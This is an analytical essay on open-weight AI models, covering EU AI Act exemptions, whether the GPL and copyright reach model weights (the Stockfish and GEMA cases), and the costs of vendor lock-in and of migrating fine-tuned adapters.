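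A closed vendor must give the insurance company documentation about the model in its claims system, but the developer of an exempt open-weight model does not have to. The public files are presumably meant to make up for this. That works for Olmo 3, but much less well for GLM-5.2, whose files contain little information about how Zhipu trained it.

### When a model loses the exemption

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, explain how the Commission interprets these rules. They aren't binding, but CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* describes them as the basis for enforcement. The guidelines set conditions on the licence, monetisation and the public files.

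A licence that limits who may use, modify or distribute a model is hard to reconcile with the Act's wording. Kimi K3 might therefore not qualify because of its revenue threshold, and GLM-5.3 might not qualify because of its security review, even if GLM-5.2 does.

The provider also must not monetise the model. Under the Act's preamble, this includes charging for the model itself, related services or technical support, though merely posting the model in an open repository doesn't count. Many developers give away weights and sell hosted access to the same model. They can reasonably argue that this isn't monetising the model, because nobody needs the paid service to use the free copy. That argument would be much weaker for a developer that kept back a necessary component for paying customers.

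Systemic risk removes the exemption whatever the licence. The European Commission's *Recital 104* page says that transparency and an open-source licence are not sufficient reason to excuse such a model from the Act's obligations. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate for pretraining is six operations per weight per token, so Olmo 3 took about

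6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴

or roughly a tenth of the threshold. The most capable open-weight models are the likeliest to cross it, and those are the ones that most businesses want.

People who modify a model can become providers themselves only if the change is significant. CADE reports that the guidelines' marker of a significant change is using more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. For Olmo 3, that would mean training all the weights on about 1.8 trillion further tokens. Even Fujii and colleagues' Japanese training used only 100 billion tokens, so nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model avoids these duties.

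The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The main change due in 2026 was the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models from 2 August.

### Two models under every test

GLM-5.2 and Olmo 3 both have permissive licences with no use restrictions, so the differences below come almost entirely from which artefacts each developer published. The entry for the Free Software Foundation is based on the foundation's provisional statements.

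| Test | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Olmo 3 (fully open) |
|---|---|---|
| Free Software Foundation | Nonfree: Zhipu withholds the training data | Nonfree on a literal reading: Ai2 published the data, but most of it is web text without a free licence |
| Open Weight Definition (draft) | Meets it | Meets it; the draft would reserve "Open Source" for models with appropriately licensed data, so even Olmo 3 might have to settle for "Open Weight" |
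| Model Openness Framework | Class III at best, since Zhipu hasn't published all its training code | Probably Class I |
| OSAID 1.0 | Fails on code and data information | Passes on any ordinary reading |
| EU AI Act exemption | Qualifies if Zhipu doesn't monetise the model and it poses no systemic risk; the copyright policy and training summary remain due | Qualifies, being well below the systemic-risk threshold; the copyright policy and training summary remain due |

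## Applying the GPL to models

Definitions of openness determine which models a developer may fairly call open. The GPL has more force, because a copyright holder can sue someone who breaks it. Whether it requires anyone to publish training data depends on whether a developer releases a model under the GPL, a programmer puts a trained network into a GPL program, or a company trains a model on code that others released under the GPL.

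### When a developer chooses the GPL

Suppose a university releases a language model under GPLv3, publishing the weights and inference code but keeping the training data private. The university hasn't broken the licence, because a copyright holder doesn't need permission to publish its own work. The GPL gives permission to everyone else, and its conditions bind the people who redistribute the model. If the training data is part of the source, those people must provide their customers with data that only the university has, though the university itself has no obligation to release it.

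Many users don't have to supply source either. GPLv3 lets people run and modify a program privately without conditions, and they may pay a contractor to host it for them. Letting customers use the program over a network, without sending them a copy, doesn't count as conveying it. The insurance company could therefore fine-tune the university's model, run it on rented servers and charge other insurers for access without supplying any source. The GNU Affero GPL, a variant of GPLv3, however, requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to offer its users the source too.

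### Shipping a LoRA fine-tune

Suppose the other insurers want to run the claims assistant on their own machines. The company trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter on 5,000 letters and replies, merged it into the university's weights, and rounded the merged weights to 4 bits each. The product is a file of about 3.5 gigabytes.

If weights are source, compliance is easy. The 4-bit file is object code, so the company must also supply the merged 16-bit weights, about 14 gigabytes. It must include the licence, mark the model as modified, and put the whole merged model under GPLv3. The commercial drawback is that any customer may give the assistant to the company's competitors.

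It is harder to settle whether the company must release its own letters. If it updates the assistant every quarter by adding new letters and training a fresh adapter on the university's weights, it never edits the merged weights, and on the upstream's-practice reading the letters are part of the form it prefers. People can consistently hold that the university's weights are source and that the company still owes its letters. Those letters probably contain policyholders' medical and financial details, which privacy law would stop the company from handing over. Under section 12 of GPLv3, someone who can't meet both the licence and another legal duty may not convey the work at all. A company that plans to distribute such a model would do better to train it on invented letters.

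If weights are object code, the company must provide the letters, its training script and its settings, as well as everything that produced the university's weights. It can't supply data that the university never released. It also can't refer customers to the university, because section 6 lets a distributor pass on someone else's written offer of source only occasionally and non-commercially, and the university made no such offer. Even a volunteer who reposts the unmodified weights would break the licence.

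That would make the university's licence nearly worthless, since it would grant a right to redistribute that nobody could use. A court would probably look for a reading that gives the grant some effect, and the university would struggle to sue people for not supplying material it had withheld. The risk is greater if others hold rights in the model. If the university had started from another laboratory's GPL model, that laboratory could still object because it never agreed to the arrangement.

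The university could remove the doubt with one sentence stating that the published weights count as the Corresponding Source. Section 7 of GPLv3 lets copyright holders add such permissions.

With a fully open model, the company could comply on either view. If Ai2 had released Olmo 3 under GPLv3, the company could direct customers to Ai2's server for the training data. But it would still have to ensure the data stayed available, and if Ai2 withdrew it, the company would have to host more than 20 terabytes itself.

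The company might try to avoid all this by selling only the adapter, about 80 megabytes, and telling customers to download the base model from the university. The adapter contains none of the university's weights, but it does nothing without them, and the company produced it by running training examples through them. GPLv3 covers a modified work only if making it required copyright permission, and it is unclear whether an adapter meets that condition. If it does, selling it separately gains the company little, because Corresponding Source includes components that a work is specifically designed to require.

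| What the company does | What it owes if weights are source | What it owes if weights are object code |
|---|---|---|
| Sells access over a network | Nothing | Nothing |
| Ships the merged 4-bit model | The merged 16-bit weights, and perhaps its letters | Its letters, script and settings, and the university's data and training code |
| Ships the adapter alone, and the GPL doesn't reach it | Nothing | Nothing |
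| Ships the adapter alone, and the GPL reaches it | The adapter and the base weights, and perhaps its letters | The same as for the merged model |

### Whether copyright protects weights

The example assumes that the university owns a copyright in its weights. Copyright generally protects what a person has created, but a computer calculated the weights. Copyright does protect compiled programs, which a computer also produces, but a compiled program carries over what a programmer wrote, whereas a model's weights derive mostly from other people's text.

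A developer could claim authorship because it selected the data and the settings, but much of that selection is engineering. Ai2, for example, used the mix of web data that its statistical model predicted would perform best, which leaves little room for an author's personal choices. A developer has a stronger claim if it post-trained the model on answers its staff wrote by hand.

The Open Source Initiative takes no position on whether model parameters need a license to be free. It accepts that they may be "free by nature" and expects the courts to clarify the matter over time. Until then, it wants every release to state explicitly that the parameters are freely available.

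Without copyright in the weights, people wouldn't need the university's permission to copy them, so the GPL's conditions wouldn't apply. The university could still enforce the licence on its inference code, and it might be able to bind people by contract if they had to agree to terms before downloading. But copyleft works partly because it doesn't depend on such agreements. A developer who chooses the GPL to keep improved versions of a model open is relying on a copyright that may not exist.

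### GNU Backgammon and its network

GNU Backgammon raises a different problem because its package contains both C code, which is clearly copyrightable and supplied as source, and the weights of the small neural network that evaluates positions. Debian redistributes the package, so it must comply with the GPL.

Allbery suspected that some developers would start over if they wanted a new network. Debian developer Matthew Vernon replied by asking what the preferred form for modification could then be. Such developers wouldn't modify the old data.

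One answer is to treat the training program like the grammar in the payroll example, and the old data like the generated parser. Debian would then need to supply the training program, which Zacchiroli found is apparently under the GPL, but not the missing data. This works only if the program can produce or collect new data without human help. If people chose the positions or corrected the evaluations by hand, the data includes work that nobody could regenerate.

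GNU Backgammon's developers are unlikely to sue Debian for distributing the network in the form they published. Debian is mainly uncertain about its own guidelines, and Vernon wanted to delay applying any new rule until after the next release.

### Stockfish against ChessBase

The developers of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, went to court over its GPLv3 licence. Stockfish evaluates positions with a small neural network of a type called NNUE. In 2021 the German company ChessBase was selling an engine called Fat Fritz 2. Stockfish's *Statement on Fat Fritz 2* described it as Stockfish with a few lines changed, such as the name and the list of authors, and with new network weights that ChessBase treated as proprietary.

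ChessBase partly agreed. Lichess' *Stockfish vs ChessBase, Round 1* quotes the company's Matthias Wüllenweber, who said the original version had tied the network to the engine so that the network couldn't be used anywhere else, and called this "a clear violation". ChessBase then released Fat Fritz 2 SE with the source code and the GPL, but apparently with a different and weaker network.

Wüllenweber's explanation follows a distinction in GPLv3. Anyone who combines new material with a GPL program into a larger program must license the whole under the GPL. Separate and independent works that merely share a disk with the program keep their own terms, unless they are by nature extensions of it. A network built into the engine's executable is clearly part of the larger program, but a separate network file that works only with Stockfish could count as either an independent work or an extension.

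Two leading Stockfish developers, Tord Romstad and Stéphane Nicolet, sued ChessBase in Munich. The Stockfish project explained when the case ended that the two had relied on the licence's termination clause and alleged repeated violations in Fat Fritz 2 and another engine, Houdini 6. Under GPLv3, a first-time violator can keep its rights by fixing the violation within 30 days of notice, which is presumably why repetition mattered. Stockfish's *Our lawsuit against ChessBase* also accused the company of hiding from paying customers that they were getting a modified Stockfish.

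At a hearing on 4 July 2022, the judge confirmed that the developers could terminate ChessBase's licence and asked the two sides to try to settle, according to the Chess.com article *Chessbase, Stockfish Reach Settlement Over License Violation Claim*. They published an agreement that November, and ChessBase stopped selling Fat Fritz 2. Extracts on the chess site Chessengeria show that it also agreed to appoint a "Free Software Compliance Officer" and to list its products that contain Stockfish on a public web page. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Stockfish* (2022) announced that the Conservancy would check ChessBase's future releases of Corresponding Source. In return, ChessBase may distribute Stockfish again in future.

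The agreement has a clause on neural networks that ChessBase offers for use with Stockfish. A reader in the forum thread *SF vs ChessBase declared a draw* took it to mean that ChessBase must put any network it develops for a Stockfish-derived product under the GPL. That would benefit Stockfish, since the network was ChessBase's main addition to the engine.

The Free Software Foundation Europe celebrated the outcome in *Copyleft-licensed chess engine wins legal case against proprietary counterpart* (2022), but the case ended without a judgment, in a settlement that binds only the people who signed it. The settlement did not resolve any of the questions that H. G. Muller had raised in 2021 in *Stockfish*, a thread on the TalkChess forum. Muller asked whether a neural network is a computer program with its weights as machine code, whether it counts as linked to the engine that uses its output,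 and what its source code would be.

The Stockfish developers could win without answering these questions, because ChessBase had copied their engine code. A stronger test would be a case against a company that shipped the unmodified engine with its full source and sold a proprietary network as a separate download. Even if the GPL covered that network, the parties would still have to argue over whether its preferred form for modification includes the chess positions used to train it.

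### Whether weights contain copies of the training data

A company that trains on GPL code needs the GPL's permission only for acts that copyright would otherwise forbid. These might include copying the code into a training set or distributing a model that contains it. Weights could contain someone else's copyrighted code even if nobody holds copyright in the weights themselves.

The compiler analogy from Debian's debate treats weights as a binary and training data as its source. If that held legally, the weights would be a translation of the data, and translating a work normally requires its author's permission. Nearly every language model would then need permission from millions of authors unless a copyright exception applied. People who use the analogy to demand the training data don't usually claim this, and they don't have to, because an analogy about which form people edit doesn't prove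 that one work legally derives from another.

Courts have begun to decide whether a model's weights can contain copies of training data. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German collecting society for musicians, against OpenAI. The court held that the exception for text and data mining covered assembling the training data, but not memorising song lyrics in the model, which was a further act of reproduction (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*).

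The court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models" (translated by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025), and it didn't need to explain how memorisation works to do so. Taylor Wessing notes that deceptive prompts weren't needed to extract the lyrics. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* explains that the lyrics were too long and complex, and the overlap too great, for coincidence. German law already treats compression and other forms of storage as copying if the work can be made perceptible again, and the court saw no difference in principle between parameters and bits on a hard drive.

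Days earlier, the High Court in London had reached the opposite result in the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had to show, among other things, that the model was an "infringing copy" under British law. Mrs Justice Smith held that it was not. She found, in a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, that the weights don't store any of the works and are "purely the product of the patterns and features" that they learned in training.

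The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* presents the rulings as a direct contradiction, and their reasoning does conflict. But both outcomes could be right on the facts of each case, because a model can memorise a famous song that appears on thousands of web pages while keeping nothing recognisable of one photograph among millions. If so, courts would need evidence about a particular work to decide whether a model contains it.

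Both decisions may change on appeal. By December 2025 OpenAI had decided to challenge the Munich ruling, with memorisation as a main ground (Preiss and Hersey, 2025, *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*). In London, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal, partly because no court had previously considered the phrase "infringing copy" in the context of an AI model (Mondaq, *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*).

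The Munich court has since extended its approach to music. In GEMA's 2026 case against the song generator Suno, it compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards detail but still holds a copy. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) lists four infringements, including memorisation in the model and offering the model to the public. The latter could matter a great deal to developers who publish their weights. Suno had also bypassed YouTube's download restrictions, so it had no lawful access to the songs, whereas people who train on public GPL code usually have lawful access to it.

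American courts have concentrated on fair use, which excuses some copying without permission. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on lawfully purchased books was fair use, as *Copyright Meets the Colossus* in the University of Miami Business Law Review explains. In a case against Meta the same year, the court considered memorisation only as a possible source of harm to the market for books. Taylor Wessing notes that the court did not analyse whether the model's weights were copies.

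In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against a defunct legal research start-up that had copied material from the publisher Thomson Reuters to build its AI training data. The court held that the copying was not fair use, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court explicitly said this wasn't a generative AI case. Public GPL code seems closer to the purchased books, because anyone may lawfully download it. If training on it is fair use, the developer doesn't need the GPL's permission, so the copyleft terms don't apply to the training.

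### Doe v GitHub

The main American lawsuit about models trained on open-source code is unlikely to decide whether copyleft applies to weights. In 2022 a group of programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex, coding assistants trained on public code on GitHub. They alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduces their code almost word for word without the author's name, copyright notice or licence terms.

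After several rounds of dismissals, one claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) and two for breach of contract remained, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026). None was an ordinary copyright infringement claim, which would have raised the question of copies more directly.

The DMCA forbids people to remove or alter copyright notices on existing works. On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of injury but upheld the dismissal of their DMCA claim. The judges reasoned that Copilot doesn't remove notices, because it produces new works that never carried them. They refused to consider the programmers' other theory, about what happens to notices on the input side, because the programmers had forfeited it.

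The subtitle of CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), "The Ninth Circuit saves AI Training in DMCA Case", overstates the ruling. The court did not rule on whether training is fair use. CCIA, a trade group that had filed a brief supporting GitHub, acknowledges that AI-generated code can still lead to copyright or DMCA liability, and that similarity between two programs can be circumstantial evidence that somebody removed a notice.

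The contract claims matter more for copyleft. One of them, according to an order from the Northern District of California, alleges that all the defendants breached open-source licences. National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case* reports that the court declined to dismiss this claim in 2024. If it succeeds, developers could enforce licence terms such as attribution without first winning on copyright. But the GPL requires source only from people who convey a covered work, so a court would still have to decide whether Copilot's output, or the model, is a covered work.

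### What copyleft could obtain

If a court followed the Munich reasoning and found a GPL program inside GLM-5.2, it would mean Zhipu had distributed the program without its licence or source. The program's author could ask for damages and an order to stop distribution, but a court would be unlikely to make Zhipu publish its training data, because an infringer can choose to stop distributing instead of accepting the licence.

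Complying could also be impossible. Much GPL code is licensed under version 2 only, which is incompatible with version 3. A model that contained memorised code under each version would have to meet both licences, so nobody could lawfully distribute it without further permission.

Copyleft would also place the greatest burden on developers who publish weights. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers conveys no copy of the model, so the ordinary GPL would impose no obligations on it, except perhaps for code that appears in the model's output.

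This limits what the Free Software Foundation can demand from Anthropic. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. According to Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money*, the foundation received a settlement notice because one of the books was Sam Williams's *Free as in Freedom*, a biography of Richard Stallman, the foundation's founder. The book is under the GNU Free Documentation License, a copyleft licence for texts.

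In March 2026 the foundation asked Anthropic to give every user the complete training inputs, the model, the training settings and the source code. This was only a mild threat, although Slashdot reported it under the title *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*. According to the Open Access Tracking Project's *FSF Requests Anthropic to Release AI Models Under Free License* (2026), the foundation usually avoids lawsuits, but said that if it took part in one and found that its copyright had been violated, it would ask for user freedom as compensation.

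The foundation's legal case looks weak. Judge Alsup had held that the training was fair use and left only the downloading for trial. The book's licence lets anyone copy it, and its copyleft terms apply to people who distribute the book or a version of it, but Anthropic doesn't distribute Claude's weights. The foundation would have a better chance with a negotiated agreement, which can include terms that a court wouldn't impose, such as the compliance officer ChessBase agreed to appoint.

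In *The Case for Contextual Copyleft*, Shanklin, Hine and colleagues (2025) propose a Contextual Copyleft AI licence, which would require any model trained on the licensed code to be open. They argue that this would give programmers more control, encourage open-source AI and reduce openwashing. They accept that open models are easier to misuse, and think the licence is justified only alongside regulation of how people use AI.

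For future code, such a licence would settle what the GPL leaves uncertain by stating that training triggers copyleft and listing the artefacts the developer must release. But where fair use covers training, a developer doesn't need a licence and could ignore its conditions. The licence would have more force in the EU, where authors can opt out of text and data mining and could then allow training only on contextual-copyleft terms. Existing GPL projects couldn't easily adopt it, because the GPL forbids adding restrictions to other people's code and a large project may need permission from thousands of copyright holders.

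Unlike the GPL, the Linux Foundation's OpenMDW licence has no source requirement. It covers the whole release with a single set of terms, so nobody has to decide whether weights are software, data or object code. Antipov reports that representatives of Amazon, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia helped draft the licence.

If the university had used OpenMDW, the insurance company could have shipped its merged model without including its letters or looking for the pretraining data. It could also have kept the improved weights closed to everyone but its paying customers, which the university probably chose the GPL to prevent.

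## What open weights do and do not remove from vendor lock-in

The insurance company that builds its claims assistant on somebody else's model also has to consider how hard it would be to switch away from it. Many firms have this concern about software in general. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *Open source has won. Now comes the hard part*, 55% of organisations in a 2026 survey gave avoiding lock-in as a main reason for using open-source software, up from about a third a year earlier.

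Dependence on a model vendor has at least nine causes, and open weights deal with them unevenly.

| What ties the customer to the vendor | What open weights do about it | Do training data and code help further? |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor can withdraw or retire the model | Remove the problem for anyone who keeps a copy, though a government can still forbid its use | No |
| Price | Reduce it, because hosts compete to serve the same model | No |
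| Choice of host | Largely remove it, at the cost of testing each new host | No |
| Custody of data | Remove it if the customer runs the model itself; otherwise a host holds the data | No |
| Licence terms | Leave it, since the licence decides | No |
| Adapters that fit only one base model | Leave it, but the customer can keep the base model | No |
| Prompts and tests tuned to one model | Leave it, but the customer can keep the model | No |
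| Serving software and hardware | Reduce dependence on software and leave dependence on hardware | No |
| The next version | Reduce it, because outsiders can train the last version further | Yes |

Training data and code matter in only one row. A customer can therefore lack a model's source, in the strictest sense, and still be fairly free to leave the vendor.

### Withdrawal and retirement

Closed vendors retire their models on a schedule. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates a median service life of 16 months across 141 dated versions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. The final notice typically came 11 months after release, so customers had about five months to move. Governments can interrupt a service with less warning. In summer 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly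 three weeks (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026).

Developers cannot take back weights that people already have. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats this as a danger because it means nobody can recall a harmful model. It also guarantees the insurance company continued access to a model, provided the company saved its own copy. If the company only rents access to an open model, the host may drop it, but the company can usually download the weights and use them elsewhere.

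Having a model's weights doesn't guarantee the legal right to keep using it. CyberScoop reported in summer 2026 that the Trump administration had considered an executive order restricting American access to Chinese open models. The Commerce Department had earlier considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), this would have effectively barred American companies from using those laboratories' models without a licence. Under such restrictions, an American insurer that had downloaded GLM-5.2 would still have the files but might lose the right to run them.

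Keeping an old model is also worth less for some jobs than others. Zhang and colleagues used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to hundreds of models, and found that a leading version's share of revenue halves within 12 weeks of its launch period. Its share of usage halved in nine weeks in programming and seven months in role-play, but didn't fall in translation. An insurer might be content to sort letters with the same model for years, but if it used the model to write software, it would want to switch long before any vendor forced it to.

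### Price and the choice of host

Only the developer and its licensed partners can sell access to a closed model. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) reports that five outlets sold Claude Sonnet 4 at identical prices, while DeepSeek-V3, an open model, had 16 competing hosts. In summer 2025, OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. Nagle and Yue attribute the gap mainly to competition among hosts, although outsiders can't see what a closed model costs to run.

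Sudden price rises are rare. Zhang and colleagues found that the list price of a closed version changed in only 4.8% of the months they observed. But lock-in still costs customers money when it keeps them from moving to newer versions that offer the same ability for less. The price of a given level of ability falls by about 71% a year, so a customer who can't move still pays $1.00 after a year for what a new customer gets for $0.29.

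Switching between hosts of one open model is much easier than switching models, but the hosts aren't interchangeable. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to competing hosts of six open models. Prices for a single model differed by a factor of up to 8.8, and response times by a factor of up to 68. Eleven hosts served Llama 3.3 70B at prices from about $0.21 to $1.26 per million tokens. In a small first test, their accuracy on mathematics ranged from 40% to 75%. In larger tests, with 150 questions each on mathematics and general knowledge, one host still answered the knowledge questions almost normally but did very badly on multi-step problems.

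More expensive hosts were faster but not reliably more accurate. The advertised level of quantisation wasn't a reliable guide either, since two hosts advertising the same level could differ sharply. He and colleagues repeated the measurements after 13 and 43 days. The cheapest acceptable host changed in 4 of 17 comparable cases in the first interval and 2 of 18 in the second, because hosts left, limited traffic, recovered from outages or got worse. A company that wants the savings therefore has to keep testing hosts.

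Nagle and Yue excluded fine-tuned models from their figures because these are custom deployments outside the standard market. The insurance company needs a host that will load its adapter, so it probably has fewer hosts to choose from than the 16 that offer DeepSeek-V3.

### What buyers do with the choice

Between May and September 2025, open models handled about 20% of OpenRouter's tokens and earned about 4% of its revenue. Nagle and Yue found many cases in which customers paid more for a closed model that scored lower than an open one on standard tests. Qwen's 235-billion-weight model beat GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions (75% against 67%) and on programming. It cost $0.18 per million tokens against $2.00 for GPT-4.1, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Nagle and Yue estimate that moving every such customer to the better open model would have saved $24.8 billion across the whole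 market in 2025.

That estimate assumes that buyers care only about price and test scores. Nagle and Yue mention switching costs, trust in a brand and aversion to foreign models as possible reasons for staying, but can't separate them. Differences in ability are probably part of the reason too. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests models on long computer tasks, Carey reports in *Mozilla Report* that the closed GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and the best open model 67.9%.

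Inertia can keep users on a model even when switching is easy. On OpenRouter, a programmer can change models by editing one line, but Zhang and colleagues estimate that only about 12% of a version's existing users reconsider their choice in a given week. At that rate, it takes more than five weeks for half of them to reconsider. The data don't include large companies with tested systems and negotiated contracts, which probably move more slowly.

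Use of open models has grown since 2025, though the sources disagree about how much. Mozilla put their share at roughly a third of real-world use in July 2026. The venture investor Tunguz calculated a 69.1% share of tokens from a June 2026 snapshot of the models that OpenRouter lists by name. Use of open models on OpenRouter jumps after each new release, so one snapshot may overstate their share. Mozilla still gives their share of revenue as 4%, which matches Nagle and Yue's figure and may date from the same period.

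### Custody of data and the cost of running a model

A company that uses a closed model to process its customers' letters sends those letters to the vendor. With open weights, it can run the model on its own machines and keep the letters there. If it pays a host to run the model instead, the host receives the letters, and the company gains only a wider choice of whom to trust with them.

Running a model in-house is expensive at low volume. Suppose the insurer uses Llama 3.3 70B to handle 100,000 letters a month, at 2,000 tokens per letter including the reply, for a total of 200 million tokens. The lowest price at which He and colleagues found an acceptable host for mathematics was $0.265 per million tokens, which would make the monthly bill $53. To run in-house, the model needs two 80-gigabyte GPUs when stored at 8 bits per weight, and these cost $2,880 a month at $2 per GPU-hour. That is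 about 54 times as much, and the two options would cost the same only at around 11 billion tokens a month.

Much of the software that serves open models is open source. Nagle and Yue name vLLM, which many hosts use. In August 2026, however, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that open models only partly address the concentration of economic power because people still need computing power to train and run them (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic sells a competing closed model, but the arithmetic supports his point for customers who insist on using their own machines. It applies less to customers who rent, since they can choose among many hosts, though those hosts may all buy their chips from the same few companies.

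### Licence terms and changes of licence

Open weights can come with any licence, so they do not by themselves remove legal dependence on the vendor. McDuff and colleagues, in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, examined 1.7 million model pages on Hugging Face and found that fewer than 650,000 had any licence. Of those, 61.5% had an open-source software licence and 12.1% had one that forbids particular uses. Licences also vary among the most popular models. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) notes that half of the ten most-used open models in Mozilla's report have a licence that the Initiative approves.

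Custom licence terms can matter greatly to an ordinary business. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for example, does not grant rights to companies based in the European Union, because the models accept images as well as text. The $20 million threshold for firms that sell access to Kimi K3 can also affect customers who only use it. If the threshold discourages firms from hosting the model, fewer hosts compete, and the price advantage of open weights shrinks.

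A developer can change the licence terms for its next release more easily than for a model it has already released. Companies too large to use GLM-5.3 under its standard terms can keep using GLM-5.2, whose MIT licence has no termination clause, but they miss the improvements in GLM-5.3.

Developers find it hard to enforce restrictions on use. McDuff and colleagues found almost no tools for detecting violations, and Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models despite an explicit prohibition. The restrictions therefore probably constrain an insurer with a legal department more than the people they were meant to stop.

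### Moving 20 adapters to a new base model

LoRA adapters, prompts and tests tie a customer to a particular model, whatever its licence. An adapter won't load on a base model whose matrices are a different size. It would load on an unrelated model with matrices of the same size, but the numbers it adds would be meaningless there. However, if a developer trains the same weights a little further and publishes the result, an old adapter may still mostly work, but the customer has to test it.

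Suppose the insurance company has 20 adapters, one for each line of business, on an open model with 32 billion weights. A better model of the same size appears, from a different developer, and the company decides to move. Assume that

- it kept the 5,000 letters and replies behind each adapter, averaging 1,000 tokens per pair;
- it trains on each set three times over, and tries four learning rates because the old setting may not suit the new model;
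- staff check 300 replies per adapter, at five minutes each and $60 an hour;
- an engineer spends a day per adapter rewriting prompts and fixing the code that reads the model's output, at $100 an hour;
- GPUs cost $2 an hour, and running the tests costs $0.265 per million tokens.

Each full pass over the 20 jobs trains on 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attack took 34 GPU-hours for 305 million tokens on a model with 6.9 billion weights. Scaled to a model with 32 billion weights, that figure gives about 155 GPU-hours for the 20 adapters, and trying four learning rates brings the total to 620.

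| Task | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training the adapters | 620 GPU-hours | $1,240 |
| Running the test letters through all four candidates | 48 million tokens | $13 |
| Checking replies | 500 staff hours | $30,000 |
| Rewriting prompts and surrounding code | 160 engineer hours | $16,000 |
| Total | | about $47,000 |

Computing makes up less than 3% of the bill, so even a fourfold rise in GPU prices would add only $3,720. Testing is the largest expense, and the company can't cut it much without making the results less precise. If 5% of the 300 replies for one adapter are wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 2.5% and 7.5%. With 100 replies, the range would be roughly 1% to 9%, too wide to tell whether the new model is better than the old one.

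The letters, replies, test cases and instructions for graders all carry over. Most of the training code does too, after changes to layer names and the conversation format. The servers carry over if the new model fits in their memory. The 20 adapter files, their learning rates, any merged or quantised copies and most prompts don't carry over.

For this purpose, the company's own letters are much like source code, and its adapters are like compiled files. A company that kept only the adapters would have trouble switching models. It could still run the old model on new letters and train the new one on the answers, which is a form of distillation, but the new assistant would learn the old one's mistakes.

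Having the new base model's training data and code would not change any figure in the table. Open weights let the company migrate on its own schedule. It can run both models side by side, move one adapter a month and abandon the move if the tests go badly. A customer with fine-tunes on a closed vendor's service has to finish migrating before the vendor's shutdown date.

### Who supplies the next version

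Once a company has a model's weights, it no longer needs the developer unless it wants a better model. For a better model, it depends on somebody continuing to publish weights, and developers have stopped before. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, then kept those of its later language models private until gpt-oss in August 2025. Alibaba published the weights of most Qwen 3 models but kept the largest, Qwen3-Max, on its own servers.

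Developers have little financial incentive to continue developing open models. If open models do a third of the work for 4% of the revenue, the savings go to users and hosts, and little money reaches the developers. The Open Source Initiative warned in August 2026 that developers of widely used models may lack the resources to sustain them. It also noted that about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads on Hugging Face, so a decision by a few developers can affect very many users.

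If a developer stops releasing new versions, the insurance company can keep training the last one on its own text, or pay the $47,000 to move to another family. Moving works only while some other developer publishes good weights. With a fully open model, the company could also train a successor from the published data and code. Olmo 3 took about $2.75 million in computing, so fifty insurers splitting that cost would pay $55,000 each, about as much as one of them would spend on switching. They would also need researchers able to train the model, who would probably cost more than the computing, and each insurer would still have to retrain its adapters on the successor.

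### Four customers

Suppose four insurers each run a claims assistant trained on their own letters. One fine-tuned a closed model on its vendor's service and can't download the result. The other three use Kimi K3 (custom licence), GLM-5.2 (MIT licence) and Olmo 3 (fully open), respectively.

| Event | Fine-tune on a vendor's service | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer retires the model | Loses the assistant and retrains on another model | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
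| The current supplier raises its price | Pays, or retrains on another model | Moves to another host that Moonshot's terms allow, or runs it itself | Moves to any host, or runs it itself | Moves to any host, or runs it itself |
| The insurer starts selling the assistant to rivals | Needs the vendor's terms to allow it | May need an agreement with Moonshot above $20 million | Needs no permission | Needs no permission |
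| The US bans Chinese models | Unaffected if the vendor is American | Must stop using it in the US | Must stop using it in the US | Unaffected |
| The developer publishes nothing more | Has only what the vendor still sells | Trains the last version further, or changes family | Trains the last version further, or changes family | Can also help train a successor with Ai2's data and code |

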